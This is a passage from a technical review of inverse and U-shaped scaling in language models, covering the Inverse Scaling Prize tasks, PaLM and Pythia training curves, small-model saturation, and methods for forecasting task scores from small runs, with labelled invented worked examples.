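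Early errors often go away. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) trained Pythia models of five sizes, with three seeds each, on 3 billion tokens. On many kinds of sentence, accuracy dipped slightly around 100 million tokens and then recovered. The researchers suspect that the models first learned which phrases sound right on their own and only later took the whole sentence into account. The published curves average all five sizes, so they don't show whether the small models took longer to recover.

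## Finding tasks that get worse during training or with size

Most early grammar errors disappear with more training, but on some other tasks, scores fall over a wide range of scale. A larger finished model may score lower than a smaller one trained on the same text, or a single model's score may fall during training. Many graphs mix these two trends because their horizontal axis shows training compute. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, call a model larger if it was trained with more compute, whether the extra compute went into more parameters or more text.

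### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most of the evidence comes from the winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest run by McKenzie and colleagues. Contestants submitted sets of at least 300 questions on which they expected larger models to do worse. The organisers also tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that exploited a quirk of one public model family was unlikely to win.

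Eleven of the 99 submissions won a prize. In every winning task, paid workers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers. Without this check, a task could show inverse scaling only because its labels were wrong, as a set of true-or-false questions with swapped labels almost certainly would. None of the 11 won the larger prizes, mainly because none argued convincingly that its task pointed to serious real-world harm.

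McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example of the error | Prize tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorised text outweighs the prompt | Asked for a quote ending in "heavy", the model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" | Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, Redefine, Prompt Injection |
| Unwanted imitation: the model copies common human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. The model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet | Modus Tollens |
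| Distractor task: the model does an easier, similar task | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" | NeQA, Sig Figs, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown |
| Spurious few-shot: the solved examples share a misleading pattern | In every example the good bets win and the bad ones lose, so the model approves a bad bet that happened to win | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra |

These causes are hypotheses, and they overlap. Wei and colleagues describe a possible distractor for each of the 11 tasks. In Memo Trap, for instance, the distractor is reciting the famous quote.

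### Recovery in PaLM, and how much of it is due to size

Wei and colleagues tested the prize tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. They classed six tasks as U-shaped (performance fell and then rose with model size), four as still getting worse with size, and one as improving throughout. The table lists PaLM's accuracy, in percent, on the ten tasks scored by accuracy.

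| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
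| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |

McKenzie and colleagues object that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still score below the small ones. The same is true of Modus Tollens, and only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, end with higher scores than they started with. The shortfall on NeQA could be noise, since the test has 300 questions and a standard error of nearly three points, but the shortfall on Memo Trap is far too large to be noise.

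Modus Tollens is also a weak test of logic because the right answer to every question is "Yes". A model can score 100% by always answering "Yes" or zero by always answering "No", so the U-shaped curve may reflect only changes in how strongly models prefer "Yes".

The 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the first step in each row changes the amount of training text as well as the model size. Without the 1B column, performance on Modus Tollens, Resisting Correction and Hindsight Neglect improves with size, and only NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs remain U-shaped.

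The boundary between the classes is also fuzzy. Prompt Injection, the fourth inverse task, is measured by loss instead of accuracy. Its loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and then 2.2 before falling to 1.7, which looks like the kind of partial recovery that counts as U-shaped elsewhere. An average over a whole task can also hide a dip that affects only its harder questions.

McKenzie and colleagues find it plausible that performance will recover on distractor and spurious few-shot tasks, since a more capable model may work out the intended task. They find recovery harder to predict for tasks involving strong priors or unwanted imitation. The PaLM results loosely fit this view. The three tasks on which the 540B model clearly beat the 1B model all belong to the first two groups, and the 540B model did not beat the 1B model on any of the five tasks in the other two. But this is a small sample, and McKenzie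 and colleagues had already seen the PaLM results when they wrote.

### Falls within a single training run

To look at training separately, McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of each of the eight Anthropic models, up to 400 billion tokens.

| Task | Smaller models during training | Larger models during training |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression | Fall | Fall |
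| Sig Figs | No inverse trend reported | Fall |
| Into the Unknown | Mostly flat, with some rise at middle sizes | Fall |
| Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra | Rise | Rise, then fall |
| Prompt Injection | Rise | Rise, then fall |
| Resisting Correction | Fall, then rise | Fall, then rise; the largest falls again |
| Modus Tollens | Several reversals | Several reversals |

Some of these changes were abrupt. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to break an alternating pattern, for example by continuing A, B, A, B, A with another A. Accuracy dropped sharply at around $10^9$ tokens in every model except the smallest, where it dropped later. On Resisting Correction, most models got worse at first and then improved in a large jump, also at around $10^9$ tokens. The 51.5B model's score fell again near the end of training.

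Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for the same effect in Pythia. They tested eight model sizes at eight checkpoints each, from 4 to 300 billion training tokens, on the ten multiple-choice prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether to take antibiotics for a viral infection. The 12B model got worse during training on eight of the 12 tasks, though the evidence for three of these is tentative.

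For each task they fitted a regression to the 64 scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = b_0 + b_1 P + b_2 T + b_3 PT.$$

$P$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters and $T$ the logarithm of the number of training tokens, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a model of a given size, the slope of accuracy along training is

$$b_2 + b_3 P.$$

$b_3$ is the interaction coefficient. If it is negative, the slope is lower for larger models. The table gives the t-values, which are the coefficients divided by their standard errors.

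| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |
| NeQA | 0.79 | −0.08 | 2.45 |

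On the first five tasks, all three effects are negative and significant. Accuracy falls with model size and with training, and it falls faster during training in larger models.

Every size was tested at the same token counts, so the three standard errors in each row are nearly equal and the t-values are nearly proportional to the coefficients. In Pythia, $P$ is about −1.6 for the 70M model and 1.5 for the 12B model. On Memo Trap, the slope along training is proportional to $-11.34 + 1.6 \times 9.71$, or about 4, for the smallest model, and to $-11.34 - 1.5 \times 9.71$, or about −26, for the largest. The fitted line rises slightly for the 70M model, is flat at around 150 million parameters, and falls steeply for the 12B model.

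A negative interaction can occur even when no model gets worse. On Resisting Correction, it would mean only that larger models gain less from training, perhaps because they already score high. A straight-line fit also can't detect a late change of direction. The 12B model was among the best on this task until its accuracy suddenly fell late in training, while the smaller models kept improving. The regression doesn't show this drop, and the interaction isn't significant.

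The t-values also overstate the certainty, because the eight checkpoints of a run are not independent and there is only one run per size. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known to get worse with size, so their results can't show how common such declines are.

The two studies agree on the broad pattern but not on every task. On NeQA, Pythia's interaction is positive, while McKenzie and colleagues report that scores fall during training in Anthropic models of all sizes. Michaelov and Bergen read the same Anthropic curves as starting to fall only in the two largest models. Such disagreements are hard to avoid on a 300-question test where many scores are near chance.

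### A toy model of a negated question

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) explain the curves on NeQA by splitting the task into two skills. To answer a negated question, a model must know how to answer questions of that kind and must take account of the word "not". They found that the first skill improves steadily with scale, while the second stays low and then rises quickly.

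A simplified version shows how these skills can produce a U. In a two-choice question, suppose that a model has a probability $f$ of handling the format and knowing the underlying fact, and otherwise guesses. When it does handle the question, it heeds the negation with probability $n$. If it ignores the negation, it picks the wrong option. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5(1-f) + f\,n.$$

These numbers are invented for illustration:

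| Model | $f$ | $n$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Large | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The medium model is more capable than the small one in both respects but scores far lower. Rearranging the formula makes the reason plainer:

$$\text{accuracy} - 0.5 = f\,(n-0.5).$$

Whether the model does better or worse than guessing depends only on $n$, and $f$ determines by how much. While $n$ is below one half, getting better at ordinary questions makes the score worse.

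The score can start to recover while the model still ignores most negations. If the medium model improves to $f = 0.9$ and $n = 0.2$, accuracy rises from 0.18 to 0.23, although the model still ignores the negation four times out of five. So a turn in the curve means the second skill has begun to catch up, but the model may still be far from solving the task.

A single score can't separate the two skills. PaLM 62B's 29% on NeQA could come from $f = 1$ and $n = 0.29$, or from $f = 0.42$ and $n = 0$. An analyst can separate them by also asking the questions without "not", since the toy model's accuracy on those is $0.5 + 0.5f$. If a model scores 90% on the plain questions and 18% on the negated ones, then $f = 0.8$ and $n = 0.1$. Wei and colleagues caution that measuring the distractor alone is imperfect, because the two skills may help each other as well as compete.

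The toy model also explains why the prompt can change the direction of a trend, since a prompt that draws attention to the negation raises $n$ at every size. Zhang and colleagues found that as they used better prompts or stronger model families, the trend on NeQA changed from inverse to U-shaped and then to improving. Wei and colleagues found that adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four of PaLM's remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written-out reasoning, accuracy on NeQA rose from about 54% in the 1B model to 89% in the 540B model.

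### How the two trends are connected

Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues found that, for most scores, models of different sizes behave alike at equal loss. If so, drops in accuracy with size and drops during training should be parts of one curve. Suppose the small, medium and large models in the toy example finish training at losses of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0, and that $f$ and $n$ depend only on the loss. Accuracy across the finished models then forms a U, going from 50% to 18% to 90%. The large model passes through losses of 3.0 and 2.4 on its way to 2.0, so its accuracy should follow the same U during training. The medium model's training curve ends at the bottom of the U and doesn't show the recovery, which happens at losses the model never reaches.

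This makes the idea testable within a suite. The 51.5B Anthropic model would reach the final loss of the 2.7B model after about 60 billion tokens, or 15% of its run, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Its nearest checkpoint is at 69 billion tokens. If loss determines behaviour, that checkpoint and the fully trained 2.7B model should have similar scores on the prize tasks, apart from the effect of the larger model's unfinished learning-rate schedule.

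The published curves mostly fit the idea that small models finish training before their scores peak. On Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra and Prompt Injection, small models' scores rise during training, while large models' scores rise and then fall. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this explanation for Prompt Injection. Into the Unknown fits less well. Scores on it rise somewhat at middle sizes, so the largest models' scores should rise before they fall during training, but the reported trend is only downward.

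The Pythia interactions also fit, provided that accuracy falls more per unit drop in loss when the loss is already low. Otherwise, larger models could not lose more accuracy over the same stretch of training, because in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula a given increase in training text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

The timing of Pattern Match Suppression is a counterexample. Seven of the eight sizes dropped at about the same token count, but larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens, so they should have dropped much earlier. The timing is approximate because the token count doubles between checkpoints, but the differences in loss are large. The formula gives a loss of about 4.5 for the 12.6M model after a billion tokens and about 3.0 for the 51.5B model. It is unreliable for such a small model so early in training, but it would have to be badly wrong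 for the two losses to be similar.

A likelier cause is that the models learn to continue patterns at about that point. McKenzie and colleagues connect this task with induction heads, and Tigges and colleagues found that such components form at similar token counts across model sizes. This would also explain why most models suddenly improve on Resisting Correction at the same time. Copying helps a model repeat a sentence exactly but hurts it when it has to break a pattern. Nobody has tested whether the same components cause both changes in these models.

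The strongest test would be a large model whose performance falls and then recovers during training, on a task where smaller models still perform poorly when training ends. The prize tasks have no known example. PaLM's performance recovered with size, but Wei and colleagues tested only finished models. The closest match comes from outside the contest, on questions about which country is larger, where the 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models overcame a position bias that the 1B and 7B models still had at the end of training.

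Recovery also depends on more than compute. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM 62B had recovered much of its lost accuracy, but DeepMind's models still showed strong inverse scaling, even though the largest was trained with nearly twice as much compute as PaLM 62B. Different training text could explain this, which is another reason to compare the two trends only within one suite.

Loss therefore seems a reasonable guide to changes late in training, but the token count may be the better guide to changes in the first few billion tokens, when components such as induction heads form.

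### Small models that decline late in training

In small models trained on very large amounts of text, the loss itself also begins to rise. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* found that the smoothed training loss of Pythia-70M was lowest at step 50,345 of 143,000, or about 106 billion tokens, and that of Pythia-160M at step 76,409, or about 160 billion tokens. The 410M model had no such minimum, and its loss was still falling slowly at the end of training.

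Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, call this decline saturation. They compared Pythia-160M's checkpoint with the lowest loss to its final one:

| Test | Lowest-loss checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy on the last word of a passage | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC, easier part | 46.5% | 43.2% |
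| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

All five got worse. The smaller models' final losses were about 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to the models from 410M upwards. Their best checkpoints were only about 4% worse than predicted, even though the learning rate had not yet fully decayed.

Godey and colleagues trace saturation to the output layer. A model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, and a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary turns it into probabilities:

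$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh).$$

Pythia has about 50,000 possible tokens, but $d$ is only 512 in the 70M model and 768 in the 160M model. A table of the scores for many contexts, with one row per context, has rank at most $d$, so every row is a combination of at most $d$ basic patterns. Matching real text may require more patterns than that. If so, no setting of the parameters gives the right probabilities in every context, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

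To test how much rank matters, they froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below roughly 1,000, regardless of model size. They also counted which tokens follow each four-token context in large text collections. Approximating the resulting table with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions removed about half of the error, but the error became negligible only with 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

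The small models also changed internally at about the time their performance dropped. The vectors in the last layer came to point in much the same direction. In the output matrix, the components had been growing more equal for a long time, but then a few suddenly dominated.

The rank experiment is good evidence that a narrow output layer limits a model, but weaker evidence about the late decline. The limit exists from the first step, so it explains why a small model's loss stops falling but not why it rises again. The abrupt change in the last layer may cause the rise or merely accompany it. Pythia's smallest models also have higher peak learning rates than its larger ones, so size is not the only difference. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, since van der Wal and colleagues saw it in most of their repeated runs of the smaller models.

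The 410M model is a borderline case. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers, close to the critical rank. Based on 50,000 sampled tokens, Godey and colleagues count it among the saturating models, but the training log shows no rise in its loss.

Saturation can look like inverse scaling on a graph of one task, but the remedy differs. In saturation, the model gets worse at predicting text in general, so an earlier checkpoint is better for most purposes. In inverse scaling, the loss keeps falling while performance on one task gets worse. When a small model's score falls late in training, an analyst should therefore check its held-out loss first.

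Saturation may also have affected the Pythia regressions. The last two checkpoints that Michaelov and Bergen used, at 256 and 300 billion tokens, come after the loss minimum of both the 70M and the 160M model. If scores on a task such as Memo Trap fall as loss falls, they should improve as loss rises. Scores at these two of the eight sizes would then seem to decline less for this reason alone, which would make the interaction more negative. Repeating the regression without those two sizes would show how much of the interaction remains.

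### Newer models and new inverse trends

Strong models now do well on most of the prize tasks. According to McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but still scored below chance on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect.

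They varied the length of the reasoning rather than the size of the model. Accuracy on the nine tasks mostly stayed flat or improved as the reasoning got longer. The exception was again Memo Trap, on which Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These results show that current methods can overcome most of the original errors, but they don't isolate the effect of size, since the models also had extensive later training.

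Gema and colleagues found new tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect with little or no reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of five sampled answers to 30% for the longest. The R1 result is only a correlation, because confusion could cause both longer answers and errors. The same drop did not appear when the researchers set R1's reasoning budget in the prompt.

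The 2026 studies look for new cases instead of returning to the prize tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from four families that answer questions about images. The study split standard tests into narrow categories and compared every pair of models within a family. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. On a jigsaw task, the 4B Qwen3-VL model beat the 32B model by 22 points, and the 4B Molmo 2 model beat the 8B one by about 21.

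Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance. Only 133 reach $p < 0.05$, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The better evidence is that 13 categories recur in at least three of the four families. Models in a family can differ in their training data and in the component that processes images, so size isn't the only possible cause.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary text benchmarks. On 115 of the 1,485 problems given to 31 models, models of up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models of at least 70 billion. Hakim attributes this to long-winded answers. When seven of the models had to answer briefly, the small models' lead on these 115 problems shrank from 44 points to 15, and the large models took the lead on the mathematics and science problems.

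The way the problems were selected probably explains part of this. Hakim picked the 115 problems because large models had failed them under one prompt, so almost any other prompt would probably help those models. Xia and colleagues' passages had a similar bias because they were generated from the difference between two models. A cleaner test would select problems with one prompt and measure the gap with a second, equally long-winded prompt before trying a brief one.

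All three studies compare finished models. If the link between size and training holds, researchers could use the checkpoints published for open model families to test whether the new failures also develop during pretraining or come from the later training that teaches a model to reason and answer at length.

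## Forecasting a larger model's curve, including its reversals

Developers try to forecast a large model's scores from small runs, because the large run may use hundreds of times as much compute. They can forecast its loss accurately, and sometimes its average score over many tasks. Scores on single tasks are much harder to forecast, and reversals are harder still, partly because most of the formulas in use produce curves that only rise or only fall.

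### From small runs to loss, and from loss to task error

The most common method forecasts the loss first and then converts it into a task score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested it on 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three public text collections. The procedure has three steps:

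1. Train a few small models and fit their loss with

$$L = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta},$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $M$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants.

2. Test the models on tasks and fit their average error rate with

$$\text{error} = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

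where $\varepsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are also fitted.

3. Put the large model's planned compute and tokens per parameter into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.

Five models of up to 411 million parameters were enough for the loss formula. For the error formula, Gadre and colleagues added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute for the small runs from $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. They then forecast two larger runs on RedPajama, one of the three collections. The loss forecasts took about 300 times less compute than the larger runs, and the error forecasts about 20 times less.

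| Forecast run | Relative error, loss | Relative error, average task error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B parameters, 900 billion tokens | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 6.9B parameters, 138 billion tokens | 0.7% | 0.05% |

If the true average error rate is 50%, a relative error of 3.6% is 1.8 percentage points. The 0.05% error is probably partly luck, since the same forecast for models trained on RefinedWeb was off by 2.94%. It also depended heavily on the 1.4B model, without which the error rose to 10.64%.

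The forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, the relative error for the 6.9B model was 26% with RedPajama and about 80% with each of the other two collections. The average covers only 17 of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues tried. They kept a task if at least one 154M model scored ten points above chance, which excludes tasks that stay at chance until models are larger.

The second formula also can't describe a reversal. Its slope with respect to loss, $k\gamma e^{-\gamma L}$, never changes sign, so as the loss falls, the forecast error rate either always falls or always rises. Fitted to PaLM's two smallest sizes on Hindsight Neglect, the formula would forecast a further fall in accuracy and miss the recovery in the larger models.

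### How often the second step works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, replotted all 46 tasks separately. On 18 (39%), scores stayed close to a straight line once the loss was transformed exponentially, as in the formula above. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose quickly.

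The share would probably be higher for larger models. Only 17 of the 46 tasks passed the ten-point test, so most of the models scored close to chance on many of the others, and chance-level scores contain no trend for a formula to fit. But the finding should still caution anyone who forecasts from small models, because those models will often score at chance too.

Small changes in the setup also altered the trends. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same line on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models seemed better at any given loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on code for their ability. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change in loss measurement reversed which training text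 looked better.

Two studies can also disagree about the same task. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, another public collection of training runs. The two studies used different architectures, prompts, and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but only because they covered a narrow range of losses. An apparent reversal may therefore come from the test format or from measuring too little of the curve. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends checking a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio before using it to forecast large models' results from small ones.

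### Finetuning to bring an ability forward

The two-step method needs small models that already score above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a method for tasks on which every available model is still guessing. They found that finetuning, which here means further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples bring it forward further. They used this shift to work out where the ability would appear without any finetuning:

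1. Take several checkpoints of a small model that is at chance when prompted in the usual way.
2. Finetune each checkpoint several times, on different amounts of task data, and test the results.
3. Fit all the scores together with a curve that is flat down to a certain loss and then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big)+B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

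4. Set $D$ to the number of solved examples in the ordinary prompt and calculate $E(D)$.

$L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and $D$ is the number of finetuning examples. $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise, $B$ is the score before that point, and $A$ sets the slope afterwards. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ determine how $E(D)$ changes with $D$. Suppose that $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.8$, with natural logarithms. The score then starts to rise at a loss of 2.20 with 3,000 finetuning examples and 2.10 with 400. For an ordinary prompt with five examples, the forecast is 1.88.

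Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B and compared the forecasts with OpenLLaMA 7B and 13B, which do learn the tasks. They used MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the word problems of GSM8K, and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, their threshold for success. On GSM8K, though, three of the 3B checkpoints had already passed the true starting point, with scores still below 3%.

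To see how early they could have made each forecast, they removed the later 3B checkpoints. The method still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. They note that these leads are far smaller than the 1,000-fold lead in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which forecast abilities that small models already had.

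The tolerance of 0.1 is generous at this distance. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, increasing compute 4.3-fold from $10^{22}$ operations lowers the loss by only about 0.09, if each model has the best size for its budget. A naive forecast that named the current loss as the starting point would also have been within 0.1. On MMLU, the law's error was 0.076 with the last two checkpoints removed and 0.664 with the last three removed. Reporting the naive forecast's error next to these numbers would show how much the finetuning adds.

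The forecasts also depended on which finetuning runs Snell and colleagues used. The table shows the error in the forecast loss when they left out the smallest sets of finetuning examples, which are the closest to an ordinary prompt.

| Smallest sets removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| One | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
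| Two | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
| Three | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |

Without the small sets, the law failed on CommonsenseQA and CoLA but happened to do better on MMLU. Replacing $\log D$ with $D$ generally made the forecasts worse. Using up to ten times as many prompt examples in the last step made little difference.

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the 70B Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. The law predicts that the ability to solve them would start to appear at a loss 0.15 lower. They estimate that a model trained on the same text would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

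The law describes a score that stays flat and then rises, so it cannot represent a decline. An analyst could in principle replace the flat part with a downward slope and see whether finetuning also moves the bottom of a U-shaped curve, but none of the four tasks tests this.

### Sorting the questions by difficulty

A flat average can hide two groups of questions whose scores move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in the results of 56 finished models from 19 families. They scored each multiple-choice question by

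$$-(1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right option as a share of the probability of all the listed options. The best score is 0 and the worst is −1. A model that gives four options equal probability scores −0.5625.

Wu and Lo averaged each question's score over the models below the level of training compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply, and sorted the questions from easy to hard. On MMLU, as training compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on harder questions fell and then rose. These changes roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tasks with emergence, but not on three tasks that improve steadily, including HellaSwag.

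For the hard questions, they suggest that distractors are the cause. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow. On average, smaller models gave 29% probability to an option that would be right without "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one.

They use the pattern in a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Choose the take-off point and set aside all models above it.
2. Sort the questions by difficulty, using the remaining models, and divide them into easy, medium and hard thirds.
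3. Plot the easy and hard groups' scores against the logarithm of compute. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a quadratic to the hard group.
4. Extend both curves past the take-off point and average them. The medium group drops out, because its scores lie between the other two.
5. Fit a straight line that converts this score into accuracy, again using only the smaller models, and shift the result so that its average matches their true accuracy.

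The following invented example has four models below the take-off point. A log compute of 0 means $10^{21}$ operations, and each increase of 0.5 multiplies the compute by about three. Because there are only four points, the example uses a cubic instead of the fifth-degree polynomial.

| Log compute | Easy group | Hard group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.60 | −0.560 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.69 | −0.545 |
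| 1.0 | −0.42 | −0.72 | −0.570 |
| 1.5 | −0.44 | −0.69 | −0.565 |
| 2.0 (forecast) | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.460 |

The average hardly moves over the first four rows, so a curve fitted to it would forecast little further change. Fitting the two groups separately gives a forecast score of −0.46. If the smaller models have an average accuracy of 25%, and each 0.01 increase in score corresponds to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, the forecast accuracy is 38%.

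On MMLU, the method predicted the rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the same smaller models did not. On an arithmetic task, both gave reasonable forecasts, but the S-shaped curve missed the acceleration.

### How far the method can be trusted

Wu and Lo chose the take-off point by eye, from a graph that included the larger models. Someone making a real forecast would not know that point. When Wu and Lo moved the MMLU cut-off from a log compute of 1.5 to 1.3, which removes models within a factor of 1.6 of the take-off compute, a cubic polynomial still forecast the rise but the fifth-degree polynomial did not.

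They also chose the polynomial degrees to suit the shapes they expected. Cubic and fifth-degree curves mostly worked for the easy group and a quadratic for the hard group, but higher degrees gave poor forecasts. The choice of degree matters because a quadratic fitted to a fall that is levelling off must eventually turn upwards. For example, if the hard scores were −0.60, −0.70, −0.74 and −0.75, they might be settling at a floor. The best-fitting quadratic would still forecast −0.71 and −0.62 for the next two scores, a recovery that comes entirely from the choice of curve.

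Extending a polynomial also magnifies noise. In the worked example, an error of 0.01 in the last easy score shifts the forecast for that group by 0.04. If all four easy scores have independent errors of 0.01, the forecast has a standard error of 0.083, about two-thirds of the predicted rise. Wu and Lo fitted many more models, which reduces this problem. But their models come from different families, so a bend in the curve may only mark where families with better training text begin.

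The opposite movements could also come partly from the way the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo print 12 MMLU questions to illustrate the pattern, with the probabilities that three Pythia models gave to each option. These are the averages:

| Average probability | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option, six easy questions | 28% | 57% | 30% |
| Right option, six hard questions | 26% | 8% | 18% |
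| Most probable option, all 12 questions | 44% | 57% | 33% |

The 160M model is the most confident of the three, and the 1B model spreads its probability almost evenly. A model that guesses confidently scores well where its guesses happen to be right and badly elsewhere, so sorting questions by those same scores labels them easy or hard by luck. When a larger model is less confident, its scores on both groups move back towards chance. This looks like a fall on the easy questions and a recovery on the hard ones, even if the models have not learned or forgotten anything.

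Wu and Lo picked these 12 questions because they show the pattern, so the table can't show how much of the pattern has this cause. A better test would sort the questions using half of the models and draw the curves using the other half, preferably from different families.

The pattern also depends on the score. When Wu and Lo used the correct option's raw probability instead of its share among the listed options, neither group got worse at any point on the arithmetic task or on a set of questions in Persian. Accuracy on the hardest questions fell to near zero and stayed there, with no clear U-shape.

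Random variation between runs can also produce a U-shaped curve. In a counting task for small networks, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, accuracy rose steadily with width, so the U came from a change in how many runs succeeded.

### Judging a predicted reversal

A model suite with checkpoints allows a stricter test than a collection of finished models. The procedure below combines the methods above with the results on loss and reversals from earlier sections:

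1. Before testing the held-out model, write down the task, the score, the loss at which the trend should turn, and the results that would count as failure.
2. Split the questions by their wording, such as whether they contain a negation, or by difficulty as measured on other models.
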